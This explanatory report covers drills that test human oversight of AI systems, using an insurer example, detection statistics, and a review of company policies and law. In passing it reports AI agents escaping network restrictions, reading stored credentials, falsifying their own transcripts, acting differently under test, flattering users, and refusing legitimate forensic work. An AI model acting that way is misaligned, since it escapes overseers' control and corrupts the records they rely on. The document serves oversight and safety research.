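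Ofqual's algorithm was much simpler than ChatGPT, but the comparison concerns the people around it. Some of them had the expertise to find the problem but not the authority to correct it. Anyone could have discovered this by reading the advisory group's terms, without a drill. The advisers in the Polish job centres had the reverse problem, because their authority existed largely on paper.

Authority is also of little use to someone who can't work the controls. EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with an automated system that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little training and information about the system, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing people on board. The system was conventional automation, not AI, but a person overseeing AI could have the same trouble with an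 off switch they have never used.

### When does a problem become an emergency?

A year before the break-in, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, examined how well governments and developers could respond if human oversight failed to constrain a powerful AI system. Their report for RAND, an American research institute, found gaps at three stages:

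- **Detection:** Governments and developers do not agree on the best warning signs. They rely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test from how it behaves in use.
- **Escalation:** Companies' safety frameworks take different approaches, and no clear threshold says when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.
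- **Containment:** Ordinary cybersecurity measures may be too weak, especially if an AI system gains control of computers or other resources before anyone notices.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write clear escalation procedures and hold regular exercises to check that they work. Their worry about escalation fits the events at OpenAI particularly well. Alerts went off and people investigated them, but OpenAI is only now defining which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate.

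A threshold can also be badly designed. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied them to ten documented incidents. At each step they asked whether the criteria would have flagged the incident and what evidence would have been available at the time. Under the criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two deserved an alert, and three were discarded.

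One of the three discarded cases was a failure to escalate a credible warning. Discarding it may be right for an international body, since "discard" only means that other countries do not have to respond. It would be a mistake inside a company, where managers need to hear about warnings that were not escalated. Criteria written for regulators may therefore not suit an organisation's own staff.

Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in the design of existing rules:

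1. Many rules require proof of harm before anyone has to report. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.
2. Rules usually assess each incident separately, so a series of small problems with the same cause may never reach the threshold. European banking rules, by contrast, require firms to add related incidents together.
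3. Some thresholds are hard to apply. A developer may have no practical way to tell from its data whether it has infringed a fundamental right. Others are clear but very high, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.
4. Rules look for events with a beginning and an end, and so miss harm that continues at a low level across many people. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerated rate of such harm and escalating when the rate changes abnormally.

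The first two weaknesses would have mattered at OpenAI. A rule triggered only by serious harm to an outside company would not have applied until the break-in was under way. The sightings in May and June and the outage in July may each have looked manageable, though together they showed that agents were repeatedly getting round their restrictions. This interpretation relies on hindsight, and Gomez and colleagues did not include the incident in their test.

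Their own criteria require immediate escalation when a developer loses control of a system, even if nobody has been hurt. That seems to fit 5 July, when responders discovered that someone had taken over the software store, but staff would still have had to decide whether losing control of one internal service counted as losing control of the AI. Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger works only if people have the necessary data and agree on the definitions.

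Their method resembles a tabletop exercise. It takes little effort and can show, before anyone stages a drill, that a rule would miss an incident even if everybody followed it perfectly, but it can't show whether a tired engineer would remember the rule on a Saturday.

### Which method could expose each failure?

The table matches each failure to the methods that could expose it. It adds one failure to the usual list, from the OpenAI case, in which the right people receive a warning but do not act. The matches rest on argument and the hospital evidence, because nobody appears to have compared the three methods on the same AI system. Here, a laboratory study means an experiment away from the workplace, and a document audit means a review of written rules, contracts and staffing plans.

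| Failure | Example | Laboratory study | Document audit | Workplace drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Doctors in Pakistan followed planted errors | Yes, for individual judgement | Only if nobody has the job of looking | Yes, including the effects of workload and missed alerts |
| Noticed but not reported | A Cincinnati trainee saw a senior doctor's mistake and stayed silent | Partly, because real rank is hard to imitate | No | Yes, if the real hierarchy takes part |
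| Reported to the wrong place | Some OpenAI staff knew about the message board, but incident leaders did not (this may instead have been a failure to report) | No | Partly, if the written route is missing or out of date | Yes |
| Reported but not acted on | OpenAI executives reportedly put the release schedule before a warning | No | Partly, if emails and decisions are on file | Rarely, because a short drill does not recreate months of commercial pressure |
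| No authority | Ofqual's advisory group could not change the algorithm's use | No | Yes for formal powers, no for informal pressure | Yes, if staff must use their real powers |
| Stop control does not work | OpenAI found another model version after reporting the family shut down | Partly, for whether people understand the control | Only if no control exists | Yes, if staff must actually stop the system or a safe copy |
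| No fallback | Commercial AI models refused Hugging Face's forensic work | Partly, for whether people still have the skill | Partly, if the plan names no substitute | Yes, if staff must work without the usual system |
| No usable record | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts that METR assessed | Partly, for whether an AI system can alter its logs | Partly, for which logs the organisation keeps | Yes, if investigators must reconstruct events from the logs |

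## How would a drill on human oversight of AI be run?

No single drill could test all of human oversight, because noticing a wrong output, reporting it, stopping the system and working without it are different tasks that often fall to different people. Researchers and others have described suitable drills, but nobody appears to have published results from running one on people who oversee an AI system as part of their job. The designs therefore rest mainly on argument, with some support from experiments and hospital drills.

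Suppose an insurer uses an AI tool to recommend whether to pay each claim. Twenty reviewers each accept or reject 200 recommendations a day, which leaves them less than two and a half minutes per claim in an eight-hour day. The insurer wants to know whether the reviewers would catch a wrong recommendation, and what would happen if the tool started making many of them.

### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills to test whether people notice an AI system's mistakes. An organisation deliberately puts errors into the system's advice and checks whether the people who receive it reject the errors.

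Hunter and colleagues call someone over-reliant if they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively on their own. This is narrower than the usual definition, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives as accepting incorrect advice. Suppose a reviewer follows the tool's recommendation to pay a flood claim that the policy excludes. The reviewer is over-reliant by the usual definition, but by the narrower one only if they would have spotted the exclusion without the tool. If they wouldn't have, they need to learn the policy, and a warning to trust the tool less would not help much.

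The narrower definition is better for choosing a repair but harder to apply, because one missed error doesn't show what the person would have done without the AI. The insurer could estimate this by giving reviewers some similar claims with no AI recommendation. It would need this comparison because people miss many errors even without AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites two trials in which scientists reviewed papers containing known errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. Without the comparison, an organisation that got similar results from a reliance drill could easily blame the AI by mistake.

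Hunter and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a hypothetical case in which busy doctors use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. It has five steps:

1. **Decide how to impair the AI.** The mistake should not be obvious, but it has to make the advice worse than what the person would have produced alone. For the doctors, any inaccuracy that could affect a patient's health is enough. Where speed also matters, organisers have to judge how bad a quick answer must be before a slower human one is better. If they can't tell, they can use mistakes of varying seriousness.
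2. **Assess the risk.** A surprise during normal work is more realistic, but a separate test environment is safer. The doctors' software could block emails from going out during the drill, and a doctor with an urgent message could suspend it.
3. **Run the drill.** The AI puts a small medical inaccuracy into about one email in every thousand. A doctor who tries to send that email fails.
4. **Check for harm.** Organisers correct any damage and watch for less obvious effects, such as anxiety, excessive suspicion of the AI, or staff turning to AI tools that nobody monitors.
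5. **Correct over-reliance.** A doctor who fails gets a warning, and a course if the problem continues. If many doctors fail, the organisation changes the process or, at the extreme, removes the AI.

The last step seems the weakest. In the phishing trials, a lesson straight after a mistake did little good, and an organisation looking for latent failures has more reason to examine its process first. A single failure is also weak evidence about a doctor, and one who sends 50 emails a day would meet a seeded error only about once every 20 working days.

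Organisers can write the errors by hand or instruct the AI to make them. Hunter and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini about a heart sound that it could usually link to the right condition. When they told it to mislead the user as convincingly as possible, it gave a wrong answer with a plausible explanation. This method takes little work, but errors designed to persuade may be harder to catch than accidental ones, so an insurer with a record of its tool's real mistakes would do better to imitate those.

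Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of reliance drills but do not report running one. At least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice with one or two seeded errors, followed by feedback. Fewer mistakes caused by AI advice in the third group would suggest that the drill had reduced over-reliance. A lower overall score would suggest that it had made the students too suspicious. No one seems to have published such a trial since. Even a good result would show only that a drill can teach individuals something within an hour, not that it can expose a weakness in a hospital.

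AI companies have tested their software in this way more than their people. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of AI agents' work. They know of no one who has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who come after those monitors.

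The nearest evidence about people comes from experiments like the Pakistani trial. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

### Choosing the insurer's errors

The insurer's tool makes 4,000 recommendations a day for the 20 reviewers, so seeding one error per thousand gives four a day, or 60 in 15 working days. Software should choose the claims at random, so that reviewers can't learn when to expect an error. It should also hold every seeded claim after the reviewer's decision, so that no customer receives a wrong payment or refusal.

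As with fake phishing emails, the difficulty of the errors will largely determine the result. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the test could not separate good reviewers from bad ones. Better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one case, the organiser removed the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The insurer could plant a recommendation whose summary leaves out a surveyor's doubts about the cause of the damage. A human reviewer might find that harder to catch than a wrong figure, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

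*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also tested AI, but its design would suit human reviewers too. The errors came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. The researchers spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, because a real paper would rarely contain so many at once, and kept a fourth copy clean to count false alarms.

Suppose the insurer seeds 20 errors of each severity, and the reviewers miss one blatant error, five clear ones and 12 subtle ones. The overall miss rate is 18 out of 60, or 30%, but it would have been 5% with only blatant errors and 60% with only subtle ones. A manager who wanted a reassuring result could get it by choosing easy errors, so the insurer should report the miss rate for each severity separately.

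### What can 60 seeded errors show?

For a miss rate of 18 out of 60, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 43%. This assumes that each error has the same chance of being missed, independently of the others. If misses cluster, for instance on busy afternoons, the real uncertainty is larger.

This estimate is precise enough to show that the insurer should not treat the reviewers as its only safeguard, because even at the bottom of the range they miss one seeded error in five. But 60 seeded errors are too few to show whether a fix has worked, unless the improvement is very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 15%, the insurer would need about 120 seeded errors before the change and another 120 after it. Each set would take 30 working days.

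The same data are almost useless for judging individual reviewers. A reviewer who checks 200 recommendations a day sees one seeded error every five days on average, or about three in the 15 days. Seeing 60 would take 300 working days, which is well over a year.

Ranking reviewers could lead a manager to praise some and send others for training when their results differ only by luck. Suppose that all 20 reviewers are equally good, that each has a 30% chance of missing any seeded error, and that each receives exactly three. On average, seven will miss none, nine will miss one, and four will miss two. There is also a 42% chance that at least one will miss all three.

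A reviewer who catches all three seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of up to 56%, and one who misses all three could have a rate as low as 44%. The best and worst reviewers on the list could therefore have the same true miss rate. The comparison would be even less fair in practice, because random seeding would leave about one of the 20 reviewers with no seeded errors.

Seeding more errors would make the drill faster, but it would overstate how well reviewers catch rare errors, because the baggage experiments suggest that common errors are easier to catch. At one error in every 20 recommendations, each reviewer would meet 60 in six days. Even that would be too few to tell apart two reviewers who miss 20% and 40% of errors, which would take about 80 errors each. At the original rate, each reviewer would need 400 working days to meet that many.

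An AI developer could have the opposite problem, with many outputs and very few human reviews. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them. If one in every thousand reviewed transcripts contained a seeded error, reviewers would see one about every 20 weeks.

Pistillo and colleagues propose seeding flaws across all the agents' activity and measuring the share that get past both the monitors and the people. That is the right measure of how safe the whole process is, but so few transcripts reach a person that the result would depend almost entirely on the monitors. To learn about its human reviewers, the company would also have to put errors directly among the transcripts they read, far more often than one in a thousand.

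### False alarms, sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every seeded error, so the insurer also has to count false alarms, or rejections of sound recommendations. This is harder than counting misses, because a reviewer who rejects an ordinary recommendation may have found a genuine mistake. The insurer could ask senior assessors to judge a random sample without seeing what the reviewers decided. If the assessors found 600 sound recommendations and the reviewers had rejected 12 of them, the false-alarm rate would be 2%, or about 80 unnecessary rejections a day across the team.

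Signal detection theory combines misses and false alarms in a way that separates skill from caution. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The theory has two main quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer can tell flawed recommendations from sound ones. The response threshold, written c, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting one. If H is the share of seeded errors caught and F is the share of sound recommendations rejected, then:

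d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 2% becomes −2.05. The insurer's reviewers therefore start with a d′ of 2.58 and a c of 0.76. Suppose the insurer then runs a training course and the share of errors caught rises to 85%. What this means depends on the false alarms:

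| | Seeded errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ | c | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 | About 80 |
| After it, if reviewers are only more suspicious | 85% | 6% | 2.59 | 0.26 | About 240 |
| After it, if reviewers are better at spotting errors | 85% | 2% | 3.09 | 0.51 | About 80 |

If false alarms rise to 6%, the reviewers have become more willing to reject claims but no better at recognising errors. That might still be worthwhile if a wrong payment costs much more than a second look, but the insurer could get the same result without paying for a course by telling reviewers to reject more claims. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy scores can hide a shift in threshold, and reports that expertise did not protect people from shifts caused by an AI tool's design.

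The best threshold depends partly on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people do better by accepting more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can do worse by accepting more when it is less accurate. Anyone comparing published thresholds also has to check the sign, because a negative c means a tendency to accept AI advice in that paper but to reject it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI overseers. The insurer's figures follow the *Beyond Accuracy* convention.

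These formulas assume that the evidence for flawed and sound recommendations follows two normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of insurance claims. The estimates are also rough, because with 60 seeded errors the insurer's d′ could be from about 2.2 to 2.9, even if the false-alarm rate is exactly 2%.

The insurer should judge the result by what happens to the claim, not by whether the reviewer had doubts, because a reviewer who types "looks odd" in the comment box and then approves the payment has noticed the error but not prevented it.

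### Escalation drills

Rejecting a bad recommendation protects one customer but doesn't stop the tool from making more. Suppose the insurer's reviewers caught 42 seeded errors but reported only six. An escalation drill would test what happens to such reports. Organisers stage a problem that one overseer can't solve alone and track the report until it reaches someone who can decide what to do.

The staged problem should be a pattern, such as the same error in several reviewers' queues, because a sensible reviewer might not report one isolated mistake. It should also require a decision, because if the drill ended when a manager opened an email, the organisers would not learn whether the manager understood it or had the power to act. The organisers can also make one important person unavailable, as Google did in its earthquake exercise.

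Drills can also test the people at the top of the route. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving senior staff at AI companies deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, for decisions the company reserves for humans, and counting how many they override. They cite a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time, though some of them might have chosen it anyway. Decisions such as whether to release a model are rare, so a company would collect too few results in a year for a reliable percentage. Even one approval of an obviously bad proposal would be worth discussing, however.

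### Stop drills

In a stop drill, staff have to halt the AI system or a safe copy of it, so they first need to know where to intervene. A shutdown can act at many levels, from the chips and buildings that run a system to the software and networks through which it acts, according to *AI Kill Switches*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026). At each level, someone has technical control, and they may not be the technology's developer or owner. The action can also be narrow or broad. A network team can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or everything.

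For the insurer, the options might look like this:

| Level | Action | Who can do it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims software | Turn off recommendations for flood claims | Claims operations manager | Nothing |
| Access to the model | Cancel the tool's access key | The insurer's IT team | All AI recommendations on claims |
| Network | Block the connection to the vendor | An outside network contractor | Every service from that vendor |
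| Model | Switch off the model | The vendor | Other customers' tools |
| Computers | Disconnect the machines | The vendor's cloud company | Possibly unrelated systems |

Feldgoise and colleagues list questions that anyone ordering a shutdown may have to answer: where the incident comes from, which action would end it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. An insurer can write down most of the answers in advance. A stop drill checks whether those answers still hold, for example whether the contractor answers the phone and whether the IT team's key controls the right tool.

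The drill needs a separate step to verify the shutdown, because OpenAI's staff found another version of a model running after they had reported the whole family shut down. The insurer could send a harmless test claim through every route it uses to receive claims. If a recommendation comes back, some part of the tool is still running.

A safe copy of the AI system suits a first drill because using it is less disruptive than using the live system. The copy should have the same accounts, permissions and contact lists as the live system, because one with its own passwords and an easy-to-find stop button would leave out the most likely faults.

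### Fallback drills

Stopping the tool helps only if the insurer can manage without it. In a fallback drill, staff do the work with the AI switched off, while organisers measure how much they complete and how accurately.

Suppose each reviewer can settle 50 claims a day without the tool. The team would settle 1,000 of the 4,000 that arrive each day, so a two-day outage would leave 6,000 waiting. Once the tool came back, the reviewers' normal capacity would only just cover the new claims, so the backlog would remain. If they worked overtime to settle an extra 800 claims a day, they would clear it in seven and a half days.

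The insurer could do this sum in a meeting only if it knew the figure of 50, and a drill is a good way to find that figure. Four reviewers working without the tool for a morning might be enough for a first estimate. They might also discover that nobody can open the original documents except through the AI summary, or that the newest reviewers have never assessed a claim from the beginning. The insurer should then decide which claims to handle first, since a family whose home has flooded can't wait as long as someone with a cracked phone.

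### Proof drills

After an incident, somebody has to work out what the AI system did and what people did about it. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technology manager, proposes an exercise for this in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026). In a proof drill, staff from several departments choose one recent case that an AI system influenced and reconstruct it from the records within a fixed time. The case file needs four things:

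- a timestamped trail of the input, the AI's output, any human changes and the final action
- a record of the system in use at the time, including its version, instructions, important settings and approved changes
- the main information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from
- the person responsible for review and escalation, the checks that took place, and any changes made afterwards

An independent reviewer should be able to follow the file from beginning to end. Bouzoukas suggests a starting limit of 72 hours for some kinds of work, adjusted according to the risk. If the team can't complete the file, someone takes responsibility for fixing the gap and the organisation runs the test again.

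A proof drill uses a real case and stages no failure, so it is probably the safest place for the insurer to start. The insurer might pick a claim that a reviewer refused two months ago. The team may easily find the recommendation and the refusal letter but be unable to say which version of the tool was running, because the vendor has updated it twice since. Bouzoukas argues for the idea and compares it to cybersecurity exercises, but gives no results. A complete file doesn't prove that the decision was right or that the records are genuine. Whether the records are genuine matters most for AI agents that can alter their own logs, as some did in the transcripts METR assessed.

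### Timing the response

Reliance drills produce percentages, while escalation and stop drills produce times. The organisation should separately record how long people take to notice the problem, how long they then take to reach someone with authority to stop the system, and how long that person's decision takes to have its full effect.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why a drill should time detection and shutdown separately, rather than record only the total. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand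 about two and a half hours after the alert. Faster alerts would have made little difference, because most of the delay came after the alert.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring similar intervals: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. They do not separately time the search for someone with authority. Without that measurement, most of the delay in the September incident is unexplained, because staff might have spent the two and a half hours waiting for permission or struggling with the controls.

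These times can also lengthen when many alerts arrive together. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 reviews a week, though they accept that staff could probably work faster in an emergency. Sending a burst of alerts during a drill would show how much faster staff can review them.

### An unannounced drill at the insurer

The insurer can now combine an escalation drill with a stop drill. The chief risk officer approves the plan, and the only other people who know the date are an internal auditor and an IT manager. In the scenario, a software update has made the tool recommend payment for flood damage that customers' policies exclude. The organisers put 30 fictitious claims with this error into 12 reviewers' queues, and the software blocks any payment on these claims.

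One observer sits near the reviewers, another stays with the team leaders and a third watches the IT team. They write down what people do and when, but do not help. The software's logs give exact times, and the observers' notes help explain the gaps between those times.

The organisers also agree to end the drill at once if a real emergency begins, if a fictitious claim gets past the payment block, or if an urgent genuine claim has waited more than 30 minutes. If nobody has reported the problem by 13:00, they will end the drill and count that as a failure. Any observer can stop the drill.

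The morning might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The first wrong recommendation appears |
| 10:20 | A reviewer rejects one and moves on to the next claim |
| 11:05 | Two reviewers compare notes, see a pattern and tell their team leader |
| 11:15 | The team leader phones the claims operations manager, who is on holiday |
| 11:50 | The team leader reaches the claims director, who orders a stop |
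| 12:00 | The IT team cancels the tool's access key |
| 12:10 | A test claim sent by email still receives a recommendation |
| 12:35 | The IT team finds and stops a second copy of the tool, which handles emailed claims |

The reviewers took 65 minutes to notice the pattern, although one of them had rejected a bad recommendation after 20. Reaching someone with authority took another 45 minutes, and stopping the tool completely took 45 more. In those two hours and 35 minutes, the tool would have made about 1,300 recommendations. If 2% of them had concerned excluded flood damage, 26 would have been wrong, and reviewers who miss 30% of errors would have let about eight through.

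In the debrief, the observer might mention seeing the first reviewer's rejection at 10:20 and ask what the reviewer expected to happen next. The reviewer replies that they had typed a comment and assumed somebody would read it. The team leader had assumed that the comments went to the vendor. The debrief reveals that nobody reads them, so this reporting channel does not work.

The facilitator can base the rest of the discussion on Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. The facilitator can ask reviewers who approved the bad claims whether the policy exclusion was on their screen, whether they noticed it and whether they understood it. Everyone who noticed it can be asked whether they had the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether a suitable action was available. The organisation needs a better screen if the exclusion was never shown, and a different daily target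 if reviewers saw the exclusion but feared falling behind.

The insurer would need to make at least three repairs: send rejection comments to a named person, give the operations manager a deputy with the same permissions, and list every copy of the tool. It should not treat two hours and 35 minutes as its normal response time, because that is only one measurement. After the repairs, it could run another drill with a different fault and different staff, preferably at a weekend.

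## Do organisations that build or use AI run such drills, and does the law require them?

Some AI developers report rehearsing emergencies, but none appears to have published the findings. The two best-known companies to promise exercises in their main safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since removed those promises. The law mostly requires organisations to have people and procedures for oversight. Little of it covers testing them, and no AI law described here requires a surprise test.

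### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI (2023) included "safety drills" in the first version of its plan for managing catastrophic risks. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, would call for the drills, and a team called Preparedness would manage them. The plan recommended at least one a year. Staff would practise for fast-moving emergencies and work out default responses, to build "muscle memory" in the organisation.

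That is mainly an argument for training. But OpenAI also wanted to know how to stress-test its response against the pressures of its business and culture, which is closer to looking for latent failures. A drill that involved senior managers and put a launch date at stake might have given some warning of the pressure that later reportedly led executives to put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring.

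The commitment was weak from the start because OpenAI's leaders made the final decision on whether to hold a drill, unless the board overruled them, and the company did not promise to publish any results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version in April 2025. Item ten in its list of changes is "deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to a more durable approach of continuously assessing its safeguards and having red teams attack them.

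The change is defensible because OpenAI was releasing models more often, and a red team can repeat its attacks on every new model, while a yearly drill produces only one result a year. But the two methods find different faults. A red team might discover that an automated monitor misses certain harmful requests, but it won't discover that the engineer on call doesn't know who can halt a test unless the exercise includes that engineer.

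OpenAI seems to have been aware of the human part of oversight. Its 2025 framework lists evidence that could show that oversight of an AI agent is reliable, including a study showing that people with the right expertise understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Such a study would be very close to an escalation drill. But OpenAI offers the list only as an illustration, and the same item allows the monitor to block the action outright instead, without involving people.

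OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan but does not mention rehearsing it. Staff can learn of an incident from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. They then judge its severity, notify the appropriate teams, contain the problem and look for its root cause. Afterwards they may hold a retrospective "if needed".

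The same document gives more detail about security. OpenAI reports that it checks its security controls with red teams, simulated break-ins and outside audits. OpenAI may also exercise its incident response plan without disclosing it, since the framework is only a public summary. But the written procedure is the only evidence readers have on whether the "appropriate teams" would hear about an incident.

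### Anthropic's promise to run exercises

Anthropic was more specific than OpenAI about what it would rehearse. In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company undertook to write procedures for three scenarios:

- pausing training because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability
- responding to a security incident that involves a model's weights
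- dealing with a severe vulnerability in a released model, or a severe "jailbreak" (a way round its safety restrictions), if necessary by restricting access to the model

Anthropic then promised to run exercises to make sure it was ready. It did not specify how often, or whether staff would have to carry out the procedures or only discuss them. An exercise on the first scenario could have been a stop drill, in which engineers halted a real training run or a copy of one, or it could equally have been an hour-long meeting.

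Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes neither the scenarios nor the promise. The governance section now has eight commitments, including protection for staff who report breaches and a yearly review by an outside party, but none on incident procedures. Anthropic probably made the change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

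Anthropic still has a plan for safety incidents. Its compliance plan for California, one of the separate documents that now cover its legal duties, describes how it would respond to one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company may still run exercises. But its safety policy no longer includes a commitment on exercises, so the outside reviewers who check whether Anthropic has kept the policy's main procedural commitments have no such commitment to check.

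Anthropic may also have less reason to rehearse the first scenario. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model nears a danger threshold. A company is unlikely to practise a pause it no longer expects to make. But it must still be able to stop a training run quickly, and in September 2026 OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop one.

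### Who can order a stop at Google DeepMind?

The institute collected evidence for the index until 3 June 2026 and could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a model's release independently of the company's executives. It recommended that the company clarify who makes such decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit.

People inside Google DeepMind may know the answer, and if they don't, asking by email would be faster than running a stop drill.

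### Which companies report a drill or a test?

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, makes the clearest claim to have run such drills. In a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies (2025), it reported holding at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. It said it had also tested whether it could return to an earlier version of a model, including models used inside the company, and whether it could quickly restrict what a model can do. It reported having a written plan with a threshold for declaring an emergency, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.

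That is most of what a good stop drill needs, but the survey answers do not describe the scenario, who took part, whether staff expected the drill or what went wrong. An outsider therefore cannot tell from them whether a drill exposed any faults.

Z.ai aimed to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. That may be fast enough when a chatbot has started giving bad advice, but it would be too slow for an incident like the one at OpenAI on 19 July 2026, when AI agents read hundreds of stored keys and credentials in less than six hours.

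OpenAI answered the same survey's question about incident response by citing a real event, in which it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the update made the model too flattering. It also described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff.

A real withdrawal is better evidence than a drill would be that staff can replace a released model with an earlier version. It is weak evidence that they can carry out other kinds of stop, such as one that requires finding every copy of an experimental model inside the company. OpenAI's staff failed to do that at their first attempt in July 2026. The institute prints only part of OpenAI's answer, so we can't infer from it that OpenAI had held no drills.

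Published policies are a poor guide to what companies practise. In the 2026 index, experts credited Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure but gave it a D− overall, and the company had published no safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic received higher grades and have published long frameworks, but neither framework now includes a commitment to run a drill.

### Rehearsing the "day after"

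AI companies do rehearse one kind of emergency, the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water, and they expect the public and politicians to turn on the industry afterwards.

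Much of the planning concerns the US Congress. Executives want to educate its members now and to shape the laws that politicians would try to pass after a disaster.

These exercises start too late to test human oversight, because in the scenario the harm has already happened. Participants may learn what their company would tell a senator, but they will not learn whether an overseer would have noticed the first sign of trouble, whom the overseer would have called, or how long the shutdown would have taken. The participants are also senior executives, whereas on-call staff dealt with OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026.

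OpenAI told Curi that its teams "discuss and work through" a range of scenarios. That sounds like a tabletop exercise, and some of the scenarios may well be technical. Anthropic declined to comment. Either company could be running operational drills without disclosing them, for the same reason that banks keep the results of staged attacks secret.

Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. If they believe this, they have a strong reason to find out soon whether their shutdown procedures work. An organisation that holds one exercise a year might get only one before the event, and would have little time to fix any problems it found.

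### Organisations that use AI

Much of the organised rehearsal for deployers has come from cybersecurity. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, held its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It held a second in September 2024, with a scenario set in the financial sector. The aim was to improve how companies and agencies work together and share information during an incident.

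That is a real weakness, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found in July 2026. But a discussion among experts from dozens of organisations can't show whether the night shift at one bank could switch off the bank's AI tool.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published an incident response framework that companies can adapt to their own AI systems. Deployers who use it don't need to write a plan from scratch, but they still have to fill in the names and phone numbers and check that they are right.

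Both efforts mainly address attacks, but many failures of oversight involve no attacker. If a routine update makes an insurer's claims tool recommend the wrong payments, no security alarm goes off, and the security team may never hear about the problem even if it has a well-rehearsed plan. To test its oversight, a deployer would have to include the staff who use the tool every day, and they are unlikely to attend a cybersecurity exercise.

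### What does the law require?

A law can require an organisation to have a plan, to test the plan, or to test it on staff without warning them. The EU requires surprise tests of its most important banks, but its rules on AI are much less demanding.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its outputs and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

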